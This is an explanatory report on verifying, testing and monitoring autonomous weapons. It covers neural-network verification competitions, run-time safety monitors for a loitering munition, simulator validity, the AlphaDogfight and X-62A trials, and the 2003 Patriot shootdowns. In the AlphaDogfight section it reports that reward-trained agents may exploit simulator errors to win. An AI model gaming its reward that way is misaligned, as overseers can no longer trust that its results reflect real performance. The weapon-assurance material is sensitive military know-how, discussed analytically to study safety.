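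Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, within a limit of 116 seconds per question. Those questions cover the one requirement that Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove on any network in 2017. The progress comes from better methods as well as faster hardware.

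The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million weights and constants, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning program settled all 18 questions about it. But each question was only whether changes to the pixels of one photograph, from a single pixel to the whole image, could make the network change its answer, so a proof about one photograph does not cover any other.

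A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In a set of 45 questions about traffic-sign networks with fewer than two million parameters, no program proved any requirement. The winning program found counterexamples for 36 of the questions, so the main problem was that the networks themselves were fragile. Programs did better on a simplified object detector, which is closer to what a weapon would use. For 66 of 72 small images, the best program proved that the detector would still find the object after slight changes to the pixels.

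Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this may make them less accurate. One of the competition's networks sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cars and birds. It classifies 57 per cent of the photographs correctly, and a leading program could prove for only 35 per cent that the answer stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 3 per cent of its range. Networks trained only for accuracy can classify well over 90 per cent correctly. An army might reasonably prefer a more accurate network, even without a proof.

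Verification programs make errors. One gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers and another gave 58, although the winner gave only one. When a program reports a counterexample, the organisers can check it by running the network on it. They usually have no such check when a program reports that a requirement holds, and they accept the result unless another program finds a counterexample. On 200 questions about small vision transformers, a newer type of image network, one program reported that it had proved every requirement, while the next-best program proved 123. The first program received full marks, although the designers of the question set had removed most questions with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose faulty programs. A certification body would need better evidence than this. Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring programs to supply proofs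 that others can check.

### Requirements that nobody can write down

A proof needs a formula for what the system must do. For a geographical limit this is easy. If the permitted area is a rectangle and the mission may last T hours, the requirement is that at every moment t of the flight

x_min ≤ x(t) ≤ x_max, y_min ≤ y(t) ≤ y_max and t ≤ T.

An area of another shape needs more inequalities, but lawyers, commanders and engineers can all agree on whether a given position satisfies them.

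No comparable formula exists for "this person is a civilian". An image is a list of pixel values, and nobody has written down which lists show civilians. Better engineering would not entirely solve this, because a person's legal status depends on membership of armed forces and on conduct, and neither is necessarily visible. A farmer with a rifle and a fighter without a uniform could produce the same image, so any formula over pixels would classify them the same way and be wrong about one of them.

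The property engineers usually prove about image networks is robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for all images close to a given one. This requires a person to have labelled the original image correctly. If the network mistakes a civilian bus for a military truck, a robustness proof would guarantee that it makes the same mistake on every similar image. The permitted changes also tend to be tiny. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerned camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a munition's distance from its target changes by hundreds of metres in flight.

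Researchers have tried using a second network as the description in place of the missing formula. In one of the competition's sets, a trained image generator produces slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verification program checks whether a classifier still identifies them correctly. Six programs settled all 72 questions. The same approach could in principle cover vehicles in snow, but the proof would hold only for snow as the generator depicts it. Engineers would have to test the generator against real snow, which brings back the sampling problem.

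People can state a requirement precisely and still choose the wrong one. In the ACAS Xu work, 35 of the 36 counterexamples violated a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. The team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the fault was in the requirement.

A system can be verified only if its requirements are precise, consistent and complete, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a working group of the engineers' association IEEE. Its example is a robot that must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. To verify this, engineers have to consider how the robot recognises a pedestrian, what it decides to do and how its brakes carry out the decision. They may be able to verify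 each part separately, but combining the results into a claim about the whole robot is hard. Legal rules add a further difficulty. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020), Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues considered it impossible at the time to turn written standards into formal specifications that verification tools could check.

The same division could apply to a weapon. Engineers could prove that its decision software never orders an attack when the recognition software labels a target "civilian" or "uncertain". That would exclude one source of unlawful attacks. Testing would still be needed to measure how often the recognition software wrongly labels a target "tank".

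### Does the halting problem rule out an ethical weapon?

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, raise a more fundamental objection to proposals to program the laws of war into weapons. They imagine a suspected saboteur who has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must release her if the software can never send a train onto a track where people are working, and detain her if it can. There is a right choice and the robot has all the information, but they prove that no robot can choose correctly for every program she might have written.

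The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If some program A could always do this correctly, a programmer could write a second program, B, that takes the text of any program and uses A to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. B runs forever if A outputs yes and stops if A outputs no. When B is given its own text, it does the opposite of A's output, so A is wrong and no such program can exist. For similar reasons, no program can determine in every case whether a harmful instruction in another program will ever run.

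The result is correct, but it only rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program. A certification body examines one weapon at a time and can reject any whose software it cannot check. This would give manufacturers a reason to write software that is easy to check, for example by setting a fixed limit on how many times each loop can repeat. Englert and colleagues concede that one can prove for many programs whether they stop, and they call their own example "admittedly artificial". They do not claim that a human guard would do better than the robot.

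The theorem also depends on there being no limit on the length of the input. In one version of the example, the saboteur promises that her software's running time is proportional to the length of its input. The question remains undecidable because the input can be any length. But a munition that flies for nine hours and reads its sensors a hundred times a second takes at most 3.24 million sets of readings. Each set has a fixed size, so the number of possible input sequences is finite, and a computer with unlimited time could check them all. The munition's memory is also finite, so it has a finite number of internal states.

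The practical obstacle to verifying a bounded weapon is computing time. Even a single kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states, far too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues showed that even simple questions about fixed ReLU networks are NP-complete, which means that a program can always answer them, but no known method is fast in the worst case.

The argument does count against promises of a universal tool for inspecting arbitrary weapon software. The stronger objection to a provably ethical weapon is that the formula defining "ethical" is missing. Even a program that could answer any question about a weapon's software would need someone to state precisely what "ethical" requires.

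### A checked monitor around an unchecked controller

Run-time assurance is useful when a requirement is easy to write down but the software that must obey it is too complex to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the usual arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller, which may include trained networks, proposes commands. If a monitor detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit, a switch disconnects the complex controller and hands over to a simple backup. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the complex controller.

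The switching rule can be short. In *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022), the monitor predicts the system's state one step ahead. The system carries out the proposed command unchanged if the predicted state is safe, and the backup command otherwise.

Suppose a loitering munition must stay inside a rectangle of desert and stop searching after eight hours. Its ground speed never exceeds 50 metres per second, its tightest turn has a radius of 250 metres, and its navigation is accurate to within 20 metres. The monitor checks once a second.

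The complex controller picks up what may be a radar signal to the east and proposes to fly straight towards it. The monitor predicts where the munition would be one second later and treats the command as safe only if the backup could still keep the munition inside the rectangle from that position. Checking only that the predicted position is inside the rectangle would not be enough, because at 60 metres from the boundary the munition would still be inside after another second but could no longer turn around in time. Flying straight at the boundary, the munition needs 50 metres for the next second, 250 for the turn and 20 for the navigation error. If it is more than 320 metres away, the command goes through. Once it is closer than that, the backup takes over and turns it back.

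The time limit works in much the same way. If the munition is supposed to land at a site 30 kilometres away, the flight there takes at least ten minutes, so the monitor has to end the search while enough time and fuel remain. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends this kind of monitoring to cars. Its monitor checks whether a high-level command would still let the car avoid restricted regions and finish within its remaining budget, whereas earlier monitors mostly dealt with immediate dangers such as collisions.

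Before an attack, the monitor would also have to check that the predicted impact point lies inside the rectangle, with a margin for error and for the warhead's effects. The same principle has helped engineers let learned software fly a real fighter jet, the X-62A. Some civil aviation standards also accept run-time assurance as evidence of safety.

When a weapon learns in use, retraining can change the complex controller without affecting the monitor. The proof that the munition stays inside the rectangle therefore remains valid after every update, an advantage that neither testing nor proof of the whole system can offer. However, the proof covers only the rectangle and the time limit, so the monitor will not intervene if the munition learns to attack the wrong vehicles inside the permitted area.

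The proof also depends on assumptions about speed, turning and navigation, which an enemy can try to break. If false satellite signals shift the munition's estimated position by two kilometres, the munition can leave the rectangle without the monitor detecting it. Designers can compare satellite positions with readings from independent sensors and widen the margin when the two disagree. If the position error grew by ten metres a minute after the satellite signal was lost, the margin would need to be 300 metres wider after half an hour, and eventually the permitted area would be too small to fly in.

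### Legal duties that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can enforce a legal duty only as far as someone has translated it into limits on things the weapon can measure. It can use a clock, a position reading and a counter to enforce the limits on duration, area and number of engagements in the diplomats' 2025 draft. It can also keep the weapon away from hospitals and other protected places at known coordinates, and carry out an operator's order to cancel an attack if the order arrives. These functions are all part of taking precautions.

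Limits on the type of target are different, because the monitor has to rely on recognition software. It could require two separate sensors to detect a radar before an attack. This would probably prevent some errors, though the same decoy may fool both sensors. A monitor can therefore do little to enforce the duty of distinction. A commander can reduce the risk by choosing an area where civilians are unlikely to be, and the monitor can then keep the weapon within that area.

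Proportionality is even harder to enforce. A monitor can cap the number of attacks or the size of the warhead used near mapped buildings. It cannot determine whether destroying a particular radar is worth the expected harm to civilians, since the military advantage depends on the course of the battle. If a commander sets a maximum level of civilian harm before launch, as some lawyers propose, the monitor would need an estimate of how many civilians are near the target, which again depends on sensors that testers have to assess. For the same reason, it can implement the duty to suspend an unlawful attack only when the reason for suspension is measurable, such as a target that has driven out of the permitted area.

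### What the munition should do instead

Someone also has to decide what the backup does. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a car's brakes have weakened but cannot decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid dangerous roads or stop altogether. For a gun on the ground, the obvious backup is to hold fire. A munition in the air can also refrain from attacking, but it must still land somewhere with its explosives on board.

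The right action depends on which limit is at risk and how much time is left. If the munition is approaching the boundary, it should turn back and may continue its search. If an attack fails a check, it should break off the dive and climb. When the search time runs out, it should return and land if its design allows. Otherwise it should fly to a disposal point that planners chose before launch, inside the permitted area and away from people, and destroy itself there. Disarming the warhead and crashing would avoid an explosion, but could leave dangerous explosives for someone to find. If the munition is damaged and cannot reach the disposal point, destroying itself at once may be the least bad option, unless it is above a town.

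Some munitions have few of these options. A small warhead that falls by parachute cannot turn back, so any checks on where it may land must come before release. Every diving munition reaches a point after which it cannot pull out, and the monitor must make its last check before then. If a family walks into view two seconds before impact, the only backup action left may be to detonate early, which could also harm them.

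The backup can also help the enemy. If false satellite signals or a forged order can trigger self-destruction, an opponent can send them to defend itself. Armed forces may respond by making the monitor slower to intervene, which would weaken its protection of civilians. Authenticated orders and independent navigation would ease this trade-off but not remove it. A certificate should therefore specify when the monitor intervenes and what the munition then does, because a proof that the switch works is of limited use if the armed forces can later change its thresholds.

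## Simulation, laboratory tests and field trials

Since no proof covers target recognition, armed forces have to test it, and range tests are slow. A team testing how a loitering munition handles fog, a decoy and jamming at the same time may have to wait weeks for fog. In a simulation, a computer generates all three, and the munition's software responds as if the munition were flying.

Diplomats have begun to rely on simulation. The draft before the UN's expert group in March 2026 mentioned testing and evaluation based on "realistic simulations". *Box IV* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected that such tests would "only be able to give indications" of how "simpler, deterministic" weapons behave, and that more complex systems "could not reliably be tested in this way". A deterministic system always gives the same response to the same input.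 Whether the objection is right depends on what a simulator has to reproduce.

### How a simulated test runs

A program called a scenario generator sets up each simulation run. For a munition that hunts radars in the desert, it might place two radars, a village and a decoy on a map, then pick a time of day, wind and cloud cover. It can either draw these at random in the proportions planners expect or work through a list, such as a covering array.

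A sensor model then calculates what the seeker would receive. For a thermal camera, the model needs the temperature of every visible surface, the heat radiation that the air absorbs on the way, and the noise and blur that the camera adds. Around dawn and dusk, a parked truck may reach nearly the same temperature as the ground, so a model that is wrong by a few degrees can show a clear target where the real camera would show almost nothing. Some simulators leave out the sensor and give the software the true position of every object. This takes less computation, but it tests only what the software does with correct information.

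A simulation also needs a model of the enemy. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes several opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for a contest of simulated air combat. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile. A better one recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response. The best learned by trial and error, with rewards for success, while fighting earlier copies of itself. An opponent that learns may find tactics that the testers did not think of, but it can use only what the simulator contains, so it cannot hide under a camouflage net unless someone has programmed one.

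A flight model updates every object's position for the next fraction of a second, the sensor model produces the next picture, and the cycle repeats until the munition attacks, runs out of time or leaves the area. The simulator records the outcome and can also score how close the run came to a failure. Testers can use this score to search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur.

The munition in the earlier example attacks wrongly only when it meets a certain decoy at dusk in fog, which happens once in 200 random test runs. Suppose the simulator outputs the seeker's confidence score for a valid target, and the munition attacks if the score exceeds 0.8. Scenarios vary in eight factors with five levels each, which gives 390,625 combinations. The testers start from one harmless scenario and try all 32 ways of changing a single factor. The decoy raises the score most, from 0.1 to 0.4,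 so they keep it and try the 28 changes to the other seven factors. Fog raises the score to 0.6, so they keep that too. Among the remaining 24 changes, dusk raises it to 0.9, and the munition attacks. The testers have found the fault in at most 85 runs.

The search succeeds because the confidence rises step by step. If it stayed at 0.1 until all three conditions were present, none of the early changes would look promising and the testers would have to go back to guessing. A search of this kind does not give a failure rate, and neither do attacks by a team that plays the enemy.

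### What makes a simulator valid

A simulator is valid for a particular question if its results match those of live trials closely enough to answer it. The same simulator can be excellent for calculating a munition's turning circle but useless for simulating its thermal images.

Engineers can first compare the simulator's parts with measurements, for instance a simulated thermal image with a real one of the same truck at the same hour. They can then fly a live trial, record the weather and the position of every object, and rerun that trial in the simulator. It is better to write down the simulator's prediction before the flight, because engineers can adjust a simulator with many settings until it matches almost any past result.

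Similar average results in simulation and live trials are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Suppose a munition fails on 5 of 50 live flights and on 5 of the 50 simulated reruns, a failure rate of 10 per cent in both cases. If the simulator predicted success for all five live flights that failed, it probably models the causes of failure incorrectly.

Even perfect agreement supports only a limited claim. If the weapon would fail in some real situation, then either the simulated run also fails, or the simulator passes a run that it should have failed. Therefore

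P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator wrongly passes the run).

Millions of simulated runs can show that the first term on the right is tiny, but only live trials can measure the second. After 59 matched flights without a wrong pass, testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the second term is below 5 per cent, and more simulated runs will not improve on that. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, they would need 2,995 matched flights without a wrong pass, the same number of live flights they would need without a simulator.

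This calculation is pessimistic because it uses only the counts. Engineers know the equations of flight well, so they have good reason to trust a flight model between the points where they checked it. They have much less reason to trust a simulated picture of a truck in fog, because a trained network may respond to details of real images that nobody thought to reproduce.

### New conditions and deliberate deception

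Laboratory tests on real images avoid the problem of simulated ones. To measure the effect of distribution shift, testers keep the trained model fixed and change one condition at a time. For example, they could photograph the same 400 vehicles with a thermal camera at midday and at night. Suppose the model correctly identifies 380 (95 per cent) at midday and 300 (75 per cent) at night. Because the vehicles are the same, the testers can attribute the drop to the night rather than to a harder set of vehicles. They can also compare the results for each vehicle. The net drop of 80 might consist of 90 vehicles that the model identified only at midday and 10 that it identified only at night, and the 90 may have something in common, such as cold engines.

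The choice of test site can make a model worse elsewhere. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many kinds of landscape but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each time the developers adjust the model to do better in the European tests, they risk making it worse in the tropics, even though the training data included tropical scenes. If one version scores 94 per cent in Europe and 70 in the tropics, and another scores 92 and 88, developers who see only the European results will pick the first. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue from known weaknesses of machine learning and report no new experiment, but an evaluator can guard against the problem by holding back images from several regions and showing the developers none of the results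 until the model is final.

An experiment on deliberate deception needs an extra control. If a model stops recognising a truck that is partly covered with a pattern, the pattern may have caused the error, or the cover may simply have hidden the truck. Testers can tell which by also testing the truck with a plain cover of the same size. They should repeat the test at several distances and angles, since a pattern that works as a change to a digital image may not work on a real object in changing light. The result also depends on how much the deceiving team knows. Letting the team query the model freely approximates the worst case, while letting it see only the weapon's behaviour from outside is closer to conditions at the start of a war.

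Developers can generate some of the difficult inputs by computer. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of testing methods for cars, that generative networks can supply extra images as well as inputs designed to cause errors. Such images help to find weaknesses, but somebody still has to check them against real ones, as with the image generators used in proofs.

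### AlphaDogfight

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has taken trained software from a simulator to a fighter aircraft, in a programme about flying and tactics rather than recognition. The programme began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams trained software agents to fight one against one in simulated F-16s. The simulator ran much faster than real time, so the agents could gather more experience than any pilot could. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, had trained on at least four billion examples against a league of 102 other agents, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the final.

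On 20 August 2020, this agent fought an experienced F-16 instructor with the call sign Banger and won all five fights. Five fights is a small sample, since an agent that beat this pilot only 55 per cent of the time would still have had a 5 per cent chance of winning all five.

The conditions also favoured the agent. DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that it had perfect information about the fight, including its opponent's exact position. Aviation Week lists other simplifications. Each aircraft did damage by holding a cone, 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, on the other instead of firing a gun. The pilot sat in a chair with a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a tight turn. In training, pilots must not pass within 500 feet of each other, but the simulator did not enforce this limit and both sides routinely broke it. Banger thought his habit of keeping a distance had given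 the agent an opening.

Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's manager for the programme, warned against reading too much into the result. He said that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed" and that the agents might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). This is a real danger in training by reward, because the agent repeats whatever earns a reward, and exploiting an error in the simulator can earn one as easily as a good manoeuvre.

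The final did include an opponent who adapted, since the pilot could change his tactics between fights, though the rules stopped the agents from learning during the contest. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents had dropped below the minimum altitude in almost half of their defensive situations. In the fifth fight, Banger took the combat down towards that limit, which Heron's lead developer saw as an attempt to exploit the weakness. The tactic failed because Heron had concentrated on removing the fault before the final. One fight is limited evidence, and it tested a fault the developers already knew about. An enemy in war would look for faults they had not found.

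### The X-62A flights

DARPA next put agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several stages of testing before a flight. Teams first run the software alone in simulation, then in simulation with real hardware connected, which can expose timing faults that the first stage misses. DARPA skipped a planned stage with small drones, which saved a year or more, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

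In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the aircraft over several days, using simulated weapons against simulated opponents. The programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the four developers, gives an example in which the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Pilots suggested tying its closing speed to the distance, and engineers built this rule into the training. The company says precision and safety improved at once.

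This is how simulation should be compared with live trials. An official quoted by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) called it critical to fly the agents to check how flight differed from the simulator. The team could update an agent with flight data and fly it again within hours.

Frequent software updates make the test record harder to use as proof of reliability. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The flights therefore tested a series of different systems rather than one system 21 times.

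In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 in the air. The team moved from defensive to offensive manoeuvres and then to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) notes that the Defense Department did not tell reporters who had won. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had said a few months earlier that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Outsiders can conclude little from his claim without knowing how the test was structured or what the scores were.

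The published results give more information about safety. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the agent, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft also had an automatic safeguard, a form of run-time assurance that dates from the 1990s. According to The Air Current, the safeguard monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the safeguard steadies it and hands control to the safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot called the agents "completely unproven robots", but he rated every test as no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight because he trusted the safeguard. An absence of accidents under these conditions is mainly evidence about the safeguard and the crew.

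According to the Defense Department, the team developed ways to train and test the agents for compliance with collision limits, combat training rules, weapon zones and clear lines of fire, "in advance of formal verification methods".

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* reports that the X-62A has no real-world sensors integrated and that its flights did not include contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The dogfights therefore tested how the agents flew and fought, but not whether they could find the other aircraft or distinguish it from an airliner.

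### Later flights, from 2025

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing tested Helsing's trained agent, Centaur, in a Gripen E, a fighter already in production. Centaur flew the manoeuvres in long-range combat, where pilots cannot see each other, and cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons, so a person still decided whether to attack. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that preparation with simulator data had begun only six months before.

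Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* (2025) reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator", but Saab counts all three as flights in the aircraft. Perhaps the Gripen flew against a simulated opponent.

In the third flight, Centaur faced a real, crewed Gripen D and used data from its own aircraft's sensors. The team varied the starting distance, speed and angle of approach, and in some runs switched off the data from command and control to see whether the agent could manage without it, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025), which carries Saab's announcement. This was a small test of distribution shift with real equipment, which the X-62A programme did not offer. Saab gave no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how much performance fell when the data stopped. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house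 AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that Saab has since flown its own agent, also trained in simulation, in a Gripen E.

A US project called Have Remy directly studied the move from simulator to aircraft. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin and students of the Test Pilot School trained dozens of agents in 2025 to evade missiles. The engineers used simple simulations and varied the conditions at random from run to run. They hoped that an agent that had learned to handle many slightly wrong versions of the physics would also handle the real physics. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A in about six flights against simulated missiles.

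Most of the manoeuvres were what the crews expected. In the one exception, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to go left, which made the crew float in their seats. The participants concluded that the agents had transferred successfully to real flight. They did not judge the project by how many missiles the agents evaded, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about the training method than about the agents' performance.

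In 2026, trials moved to uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force wants 500 uncrewed jets in service by 2032 to fly alongside its fighters. Shield AI's Hivemind software made its first flight on one of them, the YFQ-44A, in February. The test covered mid-flight changes to the mission and some initial behaviours (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). By November, several aircraft were flying in formation under Hivemind and carrying out long-range combat tactics (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Later that month, another type, the YFQ-42A, launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

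Firing at a digital target shows that the missile leaves the bay safely and that the aircraft can pass it the right data, but not that the aircraft can recognise what it is shooting at. Public information is limited on other points too. When an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A with general commands, the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*.

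One of these aircraft, a YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, about eight months after the type first flew. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of weight and centre of gravity, changed the software and resumed flights. The autopilot was a new design for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

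### How far the objection holds

Stop Killer Robots draws the line between simple, deterministic weapons and complex ones, and many engineers would use similar terms. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, calls learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", or partly random, and classical ones essentially deterministic. But much of the randomness arises during training. Once engineers have frozen a network, it normally gives the same output for exactly the same input, and a simulator can replay a scene any number of times. Randomness at this stage would still be manageable, because testers can repeat a run and count how often each result occurs.

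Delseny and colleagues also mention that data, not instructions, determine how a learned component behaves, and this second difference matters more for simulation. Suppose a munition is programmed to attack any transmitter within a certain frequency band. The simulator only has to get the transmitter's frequency right, and engineers can learn this by reading the rule. If a network decides from an image with a million pixels, the simulator has to reproduce every feature the network relies on, and engineers usually do not know what those features are. A simulated truck may look real to a person but lack the texture that the network uses.

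On this view, the objection is too broad for flying and tactics. The agents in the X-62A were complex learned programs, and they carried over from simulator to aircraft with differences that engineers could find and fix. Have Remy also gives this view some support. But in both cases the simulator mainly had to reproduce aircraft motion, which follows known equations, and the sponsors published no failure rates. For deep networks in cars, Borg and colleagues recommend simulated test cases together with a safety cage around the network, partly because reviewing source code does not work for a model with millions of weights.

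Simplicity is no guarantee either. The fault that General Atomics describes was a wrong calculation, an error that quite ordinary software can contain.

The objection is much stronger for recognising targets among civilians. The X-62A had no real sensors integrated, the YFQ-42A fired at a digital target, and the Gripen E tracked a single known aircraft over the Baltic. None of these trials compared a simulated street, orchard or convoy with a real one, so they give no reason to trust a simulator's results on whether a weapon can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier.

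If testers can reproduce a simulated failure with real equipment, they have found a defect, however crude the simulator was. But a simulated pass depends on every model in the simulation being right, including the model of the enemy. A certifying body could therefore count simulated failures against a weapon in any conditions, and count simulated passes in its favour only where matched live trials have shown that the simulator predicts failures. It would have to apply this rule again after each retraining. The rule would also leave a gap in wartime, since testers can add a new kind of decoy to the simulator only after somebody has seen it.

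## Accidents and combat use

Combat exposes weapons to conditions that testers left out, and accident inquiries sometimes record those conditions in detail. Some of the fullest public records concern two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. In the accidents described here, both systems followed rules written by engineers and used no machine learning.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

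A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station with a small crew. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which brings it close to an autonomous weapon. Hawley worked on the system for more than 35 years, much of that time as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely.

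During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged it a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Batteries engaged all nine that threatened defended areas; eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The batteries also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

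The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide, not on those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent.

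The crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") radio query, to which a friendly aircraft should automatically reply in code. The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use a second, unencrypted type of IFF that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic.

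According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. US investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

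Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This precaution failed on 2 April. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a missile and found a US Navy F/A-18.

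A press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database gives a different summary of the official finding, saying that the battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and that the coordination centre then made the same error. If Hawley is right, this shootdown is the clearer case of an autonomous attack because nobody intended to fire, whereas in the Tornado case the crew decided to launch after the computer mislabelled the aircraft.

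### What the earlier tests had found

Hawley reported in 2007 that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct this in later software, and operators did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody tested whether they could. The Defense Science Board noted that encrypted IFF had also performed poorly in many exercises.

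The Army therefore lacked test results for the computer and its crew working together. Testers treated soldiers' performance as secondary and relied heavily on questionnaires, although operators new to a system may not know what they are missing. Training made the assumption about crews even less safe. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of their skills for tracking other air traffic had "atrophied".

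The British inquiry lists eight contributing factors, including the broad criteria, the failed IFF, the isolated battery and the route assigned to the aircraft. If each factor is either present or absent, there are 2^8 = 256 combinations, and a simulator could run them all. Testers would have found it harder to think of the factors in advance, because they would have had to imagine, for example, a battery that went to war before its radios arrived.

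The mix of traffic also mattered. Suppose a classifier recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a heavy attack with as many missiles as friendly flights, about one alarm in 10,000 would be false, and a crew would be right to trust the computer. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine missiles. The same classifier would have raised about four false alarms there, nearly a third of all its alarms. These error rates are invented to show how a change in surroundings can make an alarm much less reliable even if the classifier performs as it did in tests.

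Afterwards, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. In Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added another check on decisions to fire and taught operators how to question the computer's classification.

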